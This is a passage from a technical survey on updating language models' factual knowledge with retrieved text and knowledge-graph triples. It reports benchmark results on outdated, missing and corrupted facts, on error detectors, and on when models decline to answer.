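Ripple effects are harder to manage in a collection of text, because many documents can repeat the old fact or something that follows from it. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) uses a language model to revise the stored text as new articles arrive, so a correction spreads through the collection and people can inspect every revision. Errors in a new article can spread the same way, so the paper recommends vetting articles before adding them.

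### Passages from the web and Wikipedia

Most current assistants search for text instead of triples. Lin and colleagues measured how much this helps with recent changes by giving Llama 3.1 8B text from Google results and Wikipedia. The figures are exact matches over the four half-month periods, with the same general prompt for both kinds of text.

| Material in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
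| None | 4.0–4.8% |
| Five passages | 37.3–40.2% |
| Five full pages | 47.5–52.4% |

GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama, scored only 8.9 to 11.4% without retrieval, so these facts were new to both models. Text search improved accuracy greatly, but Llama still missed about half the answers when given full pages. Exact-match scoring accounts for some of those misses.

Lin and colleagues then trained Llama to handle conflicts between its memory and the prompt. They altered the answers in existing passages so that the model couldn't answer from memory, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for finding the new answer in the text. When a passage didn't contain the answer, they penalised the model for copying something from it. With full pages, accuracy was three to four points higher than before this training, and one to two points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

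An infobox entry is already almost a triple, so a prompt containing only "(France, prime minister, Michel Barnier)" would have been a natural comparison, but Lin and colleagues tested only text.

A text search can also find the old answer. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HOH* with 96,124 questions about changes in Wikipedia articles between June and November 2024. One question is which basketball team Russell Westbrook plays for. His article named the Los Angeles Clippers in July and the Denver Nuggets in August.

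They gave three models a passage with the current answer and one other passage. This is how often each model answered correctly:

| Model | Current and irrelevant | Current, then outdated | Outdated, then current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8% | 42.1% | 70.0% |

Outdated passages did more harm than irrelevant ones for every model. The order of the passages also mattered a great deal. Both Llama models did better with the current passage first, while Qwen did better with it last.

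The prompts in this test included today's date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Dates evidently don't guarantee a right answer from models of this generation. Wikidata's dates may work better, because "end: 2021" explicitly marks a fact as no longer true, while a modification date only implies it. The results suggest caution with undated triples, because two triples that differ only in the team's name resemble the two versions of Westbrook's article, with even less to tell them apart.

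Removing outdated passages before they reach the model is difficult too. Ouyang and colleagues' simulated search engine returned an outdated document in its top five results for 88% of questions, and a current one for 87%. Penalising older documents reduced the first figure to 50%, but also reduced the second to 70%.

### Web search with newer models

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models with and without web search. The 144 questions came from three existing sets and concerned facts that typically change over days or weeks. These are some of the results:

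| Model | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

Search helped every model, the stronger ones most. Nearly half the questions came from SealQA, whose writers revised each one until leading models consistently failed, so GPT-5.4's 30% error rate after a search doesn't represent its performance on everyday questions. On the easiest of the three sets, search raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.4% to 85.7%. With only 144 questions, differences of a few points between models mean little.

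The more useful part of the study is its diagnosis of what caused the failures. Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the needed evidence. They then asked the same model again with only the correct documents. If it succeeded, they added the other documents back, and if it then failed, they attributed the failure to those documents. The automatic diagnoses agreed closely with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

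For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, most failures happened after the search. The models often had all the evidence they needed but were misled by documents that conflicted with it. Better retrieval alone wouldn't have fixed these errors, but retrieval still matters, because GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with outside search tools than with its own.

Hu and colleagues then built fixed sets of documents to see which kinds do the most damage. GPT-5.4 mini got 70.8% right with only the correct documents, and its accuracy fell as they made the rest of the set more misleading:

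| Other documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated | 64.6% |
| Outdated, plus pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus false or redated pages with visible sources | 43.1% |
| The same, with sources hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated documents lowered this model's score by only about six points, so newer models may be less affected by them than those in HoH were, although the questions differ. Pages about a similar question were a bigger problem. For instance, a search for a worldwide record might return a recent article about the American one. A triple is less likely to cause this confusion because its relation specifies exactly what the fact is about, provided the retriever chooses the right relation.

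The models judged documents largely by the dates and website names attached to them. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the names of reliable and unreliable websites lowered it by 23.6 points. A bare triple has no date or source, so the model gets neither unless the program also copies Wikidata's dates and references into the prompt.

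Asking a model to judge each document before answering also helped against false pages, raising GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when the sources were visible. But accuracy dropped from 55.6% to 52.8% with only natural distractors, presumably because the model also discarded some useful documents.

### Triples against text

The controlled comparisons of triples and passages don't use changed facts, so they test how well a model reads each form without requiring it to give up an old answer. Sui and colleagues found that triples reduced unsupported statements slightly more than Wikipedia passages did, and Dai and colleagues found that models answered better from triples than from documents containing the same facts.

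The closest evidence comes from two studies. IKE supplied real updates in a single line and worked very well on two of four old models. Jeripity Venkata tested newer models, but with false one-line statements placed before the question, which the models nearly always adopted. These results suggest that a current model would usually accept a correct, up-to-date triple. They don't show whether it would do better with a triple, a passage or both.

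Such a test would be easy to build from existing material. *AKEW* already has each update as both a triple and a passage, so researchers could refresh it with changes from after a current model's cutoff and give the model the triple, the passage, or both. They would need to run each condition twice, once with the correct fact supplied and once with a retriever that has to find it, so that retrieval errors aren't mistaken for a weakness of the format.

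Whether a graph or text search is better probably depends on how fast the fact changes. *CRAG* (2024) divides questions into four groups: static, slow-changing (no more than yearly), fast-changing (no more than daily) and real-time (over seconds). A graph suits the slow-changing group, which includes questions about many office-holders and company heads. News pages are likely to have the result of last night's match sooner than a graph, and neither a graph nor ordinary web search is a good source for a share price. Text also covers many facts that no one has entered in a graph.

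### Cost, speed and visible sources

The methods also differ in where the work falls. Some require effort whenever a fact changes, and others whenever someone asks a question.

| Method | Work for each update | Extra work for each question | When the new fact takes effect | Can people inspect the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples in the prompt | One edit to the graph | Lookup and a longer prompt | At the next lookup of the live graph | Yes |
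| IKE | Someone supplies the fact | A longer prompt with examples | Immediately | The fact, but not always its origin |
| ROME or MEMIT | A calculation for each edit or batch | None | After the calculation | No |
| Fine-tuning with merging | A training run for each batch | Almost none | After the training run | No |
| Stored passages | Adding text to an index | Search and a longer prompt | After indexing | Yes |
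| Web search | None for the assistant's operator | Searches and long pages to read | Once the search engine has the new page | Yes, though sources may disagree |

A program that uses a downloaded snapshot of Wikidata can't pick up corrections until the next snapshot. The snapshots that Thede and colleagues compared were 10 to 31 days apart, so a correction could take weeks to reach the prompt.

In WikiBigEdit, retrieval roughly doubled the time needed to process a question, and fetching 100 entries took three times as long as fetching one. Triples usually lengthen answer times too, though less than whole documents do. The total cost of keeping a system current is roughly

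C = uU + qQ,

where u is the cost of one update, U the number of updates, q the extra cost of one question and Q the number of questions. Fine-tuning has a high u and almost no q, and retrieval has the opposite. On cost alone, changing the weights could make sense for a model that answers a huge number of questions about a small set of facts. In WikiBigEdit the saving came with much lower accuracy on single facts.

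A visible source also saves the reader work, since checking an answer against a cited fact is easier than finding the answer from scratch. A weight edit provides no source, so the reader has only the model's own statement.

Looking facts up doesn't entirely remove the need for retraining. Liska and colleagues (2022) found in *StreamingQA* that adding new articles to a searchable collection updated a question-answering system quickly, but a system with an outdated language model still did worse than one with a retrained model. Retraining helped particularly with questions about names that come up often. The models were far weaker than today's, so the gap may have narrowed.

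## Missing, wrong and outdated facts in the graph

Supplying facts from a graph can go wrong in four ways. Suppose someone asks who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva:

- The graph has no triple for the club's coach.
- The graph has the triple, but the retriever doesn't select it.
- The triple names someone who never coached the club.
- The triple names a former coach because no editor has updated it.

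In the first two cases, the prompt contains other facts about the club but no coach, so the model has to answer from memory, guess or decline. In the last two, the prompt contains a triple that is false today but looks just like a true one. A better retriever would help only with the second case.

### When the right triple doesn't reach the prompt

Baek and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved triples contained a correct answer, GPT-3 6.7B was less accurate than with no facts. When one of the triples did contain a correct answer, the model was much more accurate than with no facts.

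The model's overall scores give a rough idea of how large these effects were. Let r be the share of questions for which retrieval succeeds, g the gain in points on those questions and l the loss on the others. The overall gain is then

rg − (1 − r)l.

On WebQSP with Wikidata, retrieval succeeded for 64% of questions and the overall gain was 11.9 points. On Mintaka, the figures were 25% and 1.0 points. If the effects of successful and failed retrieval were the same on both sets, success would add about 22 points and failure would subtract about 6. The effects probably differed somewhat, but on these numbers the facts help only if retrieval succeeds for more than about 22% of questions. With automatic entity linking, one-hop triples could answer at most 22% of Mintaka questions even with perfect ranking, so in that setting the facts might well have made this model worse.

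### Deleting facts to imitate gaps

Facts missing from a real graph are hard to study, so researchers usually start with questions the graph can answer and delete some of the triples that lead to the answer. The standard version of this test, from the Generate-on-Graph method (Xu et al., 2024), deletes 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the triples on the path from the question's entity to the answer, along with any other relation between the same two entities.

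Deleting triples at random breaks long paths more often than short ones. If each triple has a 40% chance of deletion, a one-hop path survives 60% of the time, a two-hop path 36% and a three-hop path 22%.

In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) ran the test on several models. They also asked each model the same questions with no graph, a comparison that many studies of incomplete graphs leave out. The table compares the percentage of questions answered correctly by Think-on-Graph, which explores the graph one hop at a time, and by their system, which tries to restore missing links.

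| Model and question set | No graph | Think-on-Graph, complete | Think-on-Graph, 40% deleted | Explore-over-Graph, complete | Explore-over-Graph, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, WebQSP | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4, WebQSP | 76.4 | 80.3 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
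| GPT-3.5, CWQ | 54.1 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4, CWQ | 55.5 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 72.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

On WebQSP, Think-on-Graph with a graph that had large gaps gave none of the four models an advantage over using no graph. All four scored lower, but the drops for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are only 0.5 and 2.1 points, which could be chance. The larger drops for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are less reliable than they look, because El Khatib and Difallah took those Think-on-Graph scores from the earlier paper and ran the no-graph test themselves.

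The scores also fell much less than one would expect from the number of broken paths. At least 40% of the paths lost a link, yet GPT-5.5's score on WebQSP with Think-on-Graph dropped by less than eight points. The models must have answered most of the affected questions through another route in the graph or from memory.

### Predicting the missing link

Explore-over-Graph tries to restore missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph. Take the question of who is married to the Prince of Wales, when the graph lacks the triple for his spouse:

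1. The model splits the question into two: who holds the title, and who is that person's spouse?
2. The program lists the relations in the prince's entry and adds others that are common for entities of the same type. It scores each added relation as ψ(r) = F(t, r) / Σ F(t, k), where F(t, r) counts how often entities of type t have relation r and the sum covers all relations. People often have spouses, so "spouse" makes the list even though the prince's entry lacks it.
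3. The model picks the relevant relations, in batches of about 30.
4. A separate program scores possible objects for the missing triple. It has learned a vector for every entity and relation from the triples that remain, and it ranks the entities by how well they fit.
5. The model chooses from the best candidates and decides whether it can answer.

On the first hop of WebQSP questions, a search limited to existing relations found the right one 80% of the time in the complete graph, 35% with 40% of the critical triples deleted and 11% with 80% deleted. Adding relations by type kept the figure between 77% and 78% at all three levels. Predicting the right entity was much harder, and its average rank among the candidates fell from 2nd to 15th and then to 51st as more triples were deleted. Failed retrieval accounted for 84% of the system's wrong answers on WebQSP with the complete graph and 93%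 with 80% deleted. In the remaining cases, the system retrieved the right answer but the model chose another.

El Khatib and Difallah argue that the system's results can't come mainly from memorised facts, because the models score much lower without a graph. The gap is that large for Claude Opus 4.8 with a complete graph, but not in general. With 40% of the critical triples deleted, GPT-3.5 scored only 1.6 points more on either set than it did with no graph, and GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points more on CWQ.

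They also used BRINK, a Wikidata test that deletes only triples that logical rules could restore from the remaining ones. Their method's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.52, while that of StructGPT, another untrained method, fell from 0.81 to 0.40.

This approach suits facts that follow a pattern, such as the language someone speaks. It is much less suited to recent changes. If a football club appointed a new coach last week, there is no way to infer who it is from the old triples, and the most plausible candidate may well be the previous coach.

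### Which missing facts matter

Some missing facts lower a system's score far more than others. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions from the Wikidata set that Zhang and colleagues built to replace WebQSP. Each question came with a small graph of supporting facts. *MissDiag* removed up to 30% of these facts in four ways: at random, starting with those around the question's entity (but never any that included the answer), starting with the most common relation, and starting with those closest to the answer. The table shows how many F1 points six of the systems lost, with negative numbers meaning the score improved.

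| System | F1, all facts | Random | Around the question's entity | By relation | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, triples in the prompt | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, triples in the prompt | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, triples in the prompt | 84.4 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 15.8 |
| Think-on-Graph, with Qwen2.5 7B | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
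| Generate-on-Graph, with Qwen2.5 7B | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| NSM, a trained graph model | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |

Removing facts near the answer hurt all 13 systems most, by 10.3 to 21.3 points, as expected, because those facts include the one that states the answer. Removing facts around the question's entity mattered little for most systems, which lost a few points at most, and NSM improved by 24 points. An entry can therefore have dozens of triples and still be useless for a question if it lacks the one the question needs, so the size of an entry is a poor guide to its coverage.

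The loss was also larger for questions with several answers. When facts near the answer were removed, the language models with triples in the prompt lost an average of 30.2 points on these questions and 14.4 on questions with one answer.

The first three rows are the closest to KAPING. With all the facts available, listing them in the prompt for Qwen2.5 7B worked better than running Think-on-Graph or Generate-on-Graph with the same model. However, Wang and colleagues gave every system a small set of mostly relevant facts, and searching matters more when a system has to find those facts in all of Wikidata.

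### Filling the gap from memory

When Generate-on-Graph reaches a missing link, it has the language model write the missing triple from parametric knowledge, then continues as if the triple had come from the graph. For facts that have changed, this can bring back the outdated knowledge that the graph was meant to correct. If the graph has no current coach for a club, the model will tend to supply the coach it learned in training and base its later reasoning on the old name.

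*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) checked the links that Generate-on-Graph added using Qwen2.5 7B after the test had deleted 40% of the critical triples. Only 2.6% of the 507 links on CWQ and 13.5% of the 370 on WebQSP exactly matched a deleted triple. These figures understate how many were true, because a true link may use different wording or state a fact that the test didn't delete.

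Kang and colleagues tested whether new links can be checked against text. They took the links that were correct according to the original graph and searched 6,040 Wikipedia articles for any single passage that stated the same fact. They found no such passage for 76% to 96% of these links, depending on the test and the method that proposed them. For example, the graph lists English as a language spoken in Cyprus, but the only text containing both names was about James II of Cyprus. In the one case where they published the full breakdown, 4% of the correct links and 4% of the wrong ones had a supporting passage.

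This result probably doesn't apply equally to all facts. The search covered a small part of Wikipedia and required one passage to mention both entities by name. Many Freebase triples also pass through unnamed nodes, which no article would mention. A sentence naming a club's new coach should be much easier to find. The result is more useful as a warning against judging every missing fact by its support in text than as an estimate of how many current facts lack a source.

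Kang and colleagues' own system, TGComplete, looks for the missing fact in text and leaves the gap open if the support is too weak. It scores each candidate as

s = 0.35m + 0.65e,

where m runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of articles that mention both entities. The value of e is 1 if the language model judges that a passage states the fact, 0.6 if it is uncertain and 0 if the passage doesn't state it. The program accepts the link if s is at least 0.5. A clear statement in one article is therefore enough, and no number of joint mentions can make up for text that doesn't state the fact.

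Generate-on-Graph and TGComplete had similar accuracy on all four tests of 300 questions, and the differences could be due to chance. On the tests with 40% of the critical triples deleted, 91% to 97% of the correct answers didn't depend on any unsupported link. Most of these could be reached through the graph's original triples, and others came from the model's memory (31% of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers on CWQ). Leaving out doubtful links therefore reduced accuracy very little.

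TGComplete discarded many correct links, which made up 24% of the links it rejected on CWQ and 50% on WebQSP. Of the links it accepted on WebQSP, 21% exactly matched a deleted triple. The two WebQSP figures probably use different definitions of a correct link, since otherwise the filter would be keeping worse links than it rejected.

TGComplete can also block updates to facts that have changed. For relations it treats as having a single value, such as a country's capital or a person's spouse, it rejects any candidate that conflicts with a triple already in the graph. If someone has remarried and the graph still lists the former spouse, TGComplete will reject the triple naming the new spouse.

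Kang and colleagues also tested 200 questions that require recent facts, such as events in 2025. Generate-on-Graph answered 13.5% correctly and TGComplete 14.5%, so neither the model's memory nor this limited text search helped much with new facts.

### Deliberately corrupted graphs

A missing fact leaves the model roughly where it started, apart from the distraction. A wrong one can replace a correct answer. Sui and colleagues measured this with OKGQA-P, a version of their long-answer test in which they damaged the graph in four ways:

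- deleting triples
- replacing a triple's object with an entity that has no link to the subject
- swapping the relations of two triples
- replacing a triple's relation with a different one, chosen by a scoring model

The experiments varied the share of damaged triples from none to all. With separate triples or paths in the prompt, answers remained more factual than those from a model reasoning without a graph until about half of the triples were damaged, or about 40% when the damage consisted of replaced relations. Damage had less effect when the prompt contained connected parts of the graph, perhaps because the surrounding facts made a wrong one easier to discount.

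Sui and colleagues conclude that graphs reduce hallucination even when they are partly contaminated, and that Wikidata is unlikely to be close to 50% wrong. They didn't measure Wikidata's error rate, but the second claim is surely true. It is much less reassuring than it sounds, because Jeripity Venkata found that current models adopt a single false statement 85% to 99% of the time when it comes just before the question.

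These two results are compatible. An answer in OKGQA draws on many triples, so one false triple makes only one of many statements wrong. The answer to "Who coaches this club?" depends on a single triple, so the whole answer is wrong if that triple is false.

Whether a graph with errors helps on average depends on how good the model is without it. Suppose that a model would be right with probability k on its own, that the supplied triple is wrong with probability e, and that the model follows the triple with probability f. Its accuracy with the triple is

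f(1 − e) + (1 − f)k,

which is higher than k only if 1 − e is higher than k. In other words, the triple helps if it is more likely to be right than the model is. The readiness to follow it affects how large the gain or loss is, but not which of the two it is.

About 54% of GPT-4o's statements in OKGQA passed the Wikipedia check when it reasoned without a graph. If a graph stops helping once its error rate matches the model's own, the benefit should disappear when about 46% of the triples are wrong, which is close to the 50% limit that Sui and colleagues found. The agreement may be partly luck, since this rule ignores the difference between a missing triple and a false one. But it suggests that the limit was so high because the models did poorly on this test without a graph. For questions that a model already gets right 95% of the time, an error rate of 5% in the graph would cancel the benefit.

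For facts that changed after a model's training, however, the model's own answer is nearly always wrong, so even a rather unreliable graph would be an improvement.

### How far behind Wikidata is

Few studies seem to have directly measured how quickly Wikidata records changes. Most studies of outdated knowledge, including DyKnow, use Wikidata as their answer key, so they can't detect its delays. If an entry was out of date when Mousavi and colleagues collected it, a model that gave the current name would have been marked wrong.

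Zhu and colleagues had to replace Wikidata's dates for athletes when they built EvolveBench, which is the clearest sign of errors in the graph. Such errors are probably rarer for heads of state, since far more people notice when a president changes than when a second-division goalkeeper transfers.

A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. If a fact changes every T days on average and editors take D days to record each change, the entry is out of date for about D/T of the time. Take a post that changes hands every four years. These delays are invented for illustration:

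| Source of the answer | Delay | Share of the time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Entry that editors update within two weeks | 14 days | 1% |
| The same entry, read from a month-old download | 44 days | 3% |
| Neglected entry | 1 year | 25% |
| Model 18 months past its knowledge cutoff | 18 months | 38% |

Even a graph entry that hasn't been updated in years can be better than an old model's memory. But a newly released model may have learned about a change that no editor has entered in the graph. Adding the old triple to the prompt would then replace a correct answer with an outdated one. Freebase's entry for the president of Peru can cause this error.

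A missing end date can make an outdated fact look current. If an editor adds a player's new club but forgets to add an end date to the old one, the graph shows two current clubs. If nobody records the transfer, the old club still has a start date and no end date, just as a current club would. Copying Wikidata's dates into the prompt helps in the first case, because the model can choose the club with the later start date, but not in the second.

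### Catching errors after the answer

Another option is to check the answer before showing it. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, trained a small program to do this for KAPING. They changed KAPING so that the model had to choose its answers from the entities in the retrieved part of the graph or reply "unknown".

In the same part of the graph, the program then marks the entities named in the question and those the language model chose, adds a node for the question itself, and links that node to the question's entities. A neural network passes information along the links, and a final step labels each chosen answer as right or wrong. The network has about 2.5 million trainable parameters and uses an existing embedding model with about 355 million parameters to encode the text. The check needs no further calls to the language model.

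The table shows its F1 scores for detecting wrong answers from Llama 4 Scout. PUGG is a set of Polish questions that uses Wikidata.

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Ten repeated answers, compared for consistency | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge (best result) | 59.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Labelling every answer with the most common verdict | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

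F1 is a poor guide on CWQ and PUGG, as the last row shows. More than 71% of the model's answers were wrong, so a program that rejected every answer would score 83.5. KG-Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 94.2 on CWQ and 90.0 on PUGG, compared with about 72 for a program with no useful information. KG-Guard is therefore a good detector on all three sets, although F1 shows this clearly only on WebQSP.

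Sawczyn and colleagues then told the model which of its answers looked wrong and asked it to try again, up to five times. The F1 score rose from 59.5 to 72.5 on WebQSP, from 57.2 to 71.7 on CWQ and from 53.1 to 67.2 on PUGG. Most of the improvement came after the first retry.

KG-Guard is better at detecting when a model misuses the graph than when the graph itself is wrong. If the graph lists a former coach as the current one and the model repeats the name, the answer still matches the graph. The training labels can make this worse, because they mark an answer wrong whenever it differs from the test set's answer key, and many of WebQSP's answers are outdated. The retries also use the same part of the graph, so they can't recover an answer that retrieval missed. Each combination of model and retriever needs its own trained detector.

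A different kind of check uses the graph's ontology, a formal description of the types of things in the graph and how relations may connect them. If the ontology allows only people to have birth dates and does not allow a city to be a person, a program can reject a query for a city's birth date. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested such checks on queries that seven models wrote for UniProt, a protein database. Each model answered 210 questions three times, and 3,383 of the answers included a query that the checks could examine.

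| Source of the rules | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology by the database's experts | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Patterns in the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Written by a language model from a disguised summary of the data | 5.0% | 1.8% |

If a quarter of all answers are wrong, about 27% of the answers that the experts' ontology flags would be wrong, barely more than the 25% expected from flagging at random. For rules drawn from the data, the figure would be about 44%, but they miss more than nine out of ten errors. Most false alarms from the experts' ontology arose because the database uses terms the ontology doesn't define, or because the ontology implies something the data don't state outright.

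The flags still helped somewhat. When a model got a specific explanation and tried again, it corrected 28% of the flagged wrong answers and made only 1% of the flagged correct ones wrong. A language model acting as judge was better at spotting errors, but retrying after its flags made more correct answers wrong than it fixed.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested written queries, so their rates don't carry over directly to triples in a prompt, but the main limitation of the checks would apply to both. Most of the errors that the checks missed were queries that followed the wrong path or used the wrong filter but had correct types. An outdated triple also has correct types. A player's former club is still a club, and it satisfies every rule about which things can have members. Detecting that the triple is outdated requires a newer source or an end date.

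### Declining to answer

KAPING's original prompt doesn't give the model the option of saying that the supplied triples lack the answer. GPT-3 6.7B's accuracy fell when retrieval failed, which shows that it often gave wrong answers to questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

The modified version of KAPING that Sawczyn and colleagues used allows the reply "unknown". Llama 4 Scout gave it for roughly 17% of WebQSP questions, 38% of CWQ questions and 21% of PUGG questions, assuming that each such reply covers one question. The rate was highest on CWQ, where the chains are longest. Even there, wrong answers made up 55% of everything the model returned and "unknown" 23%. These figures aren't split by whether the answer was in the supplied facts, so they don't measure how often the model declined when it should have. A fair test would report how often a model declines when the supplied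 facts contain the answer and how often it declines when they don't.

Declining isn't always the best choice, because the model may know the answer anyway. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the probability p of being right satisfies

p > c / (1 + c).

When retrieval failed, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy was 42.8% with KAPING's usual instruction and 51.4% with the cautious one. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the model should answer only when its accuracy is above 50%, so it should decline with the usual instruction and answer with the cautious one. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct one gains, the threshold is 75% and the model should decline with both. Most of the tests here give no credit for declining, which encourages developers to build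 systems that guess.

The average also hides the difference between facts that seldom change and facts that change often, which matters most for outdated knowledge. Falling back on memory is reasonable for a question about where a singer died, but risky for one about who runs a company, because the model's answer may be years old. The model's confidence does not reliably show which answers are outdated, since Elbadry and colleagues found that many outdated answers had higher confidence than typical correct ones. A program could instead use the relation to decide, letting the model answer from memory when the relation's values seldom change. For posts, clubs and other relations that change often, it could have the model say that it found no current record and give the answer it remembers with its knowledge cutoff.
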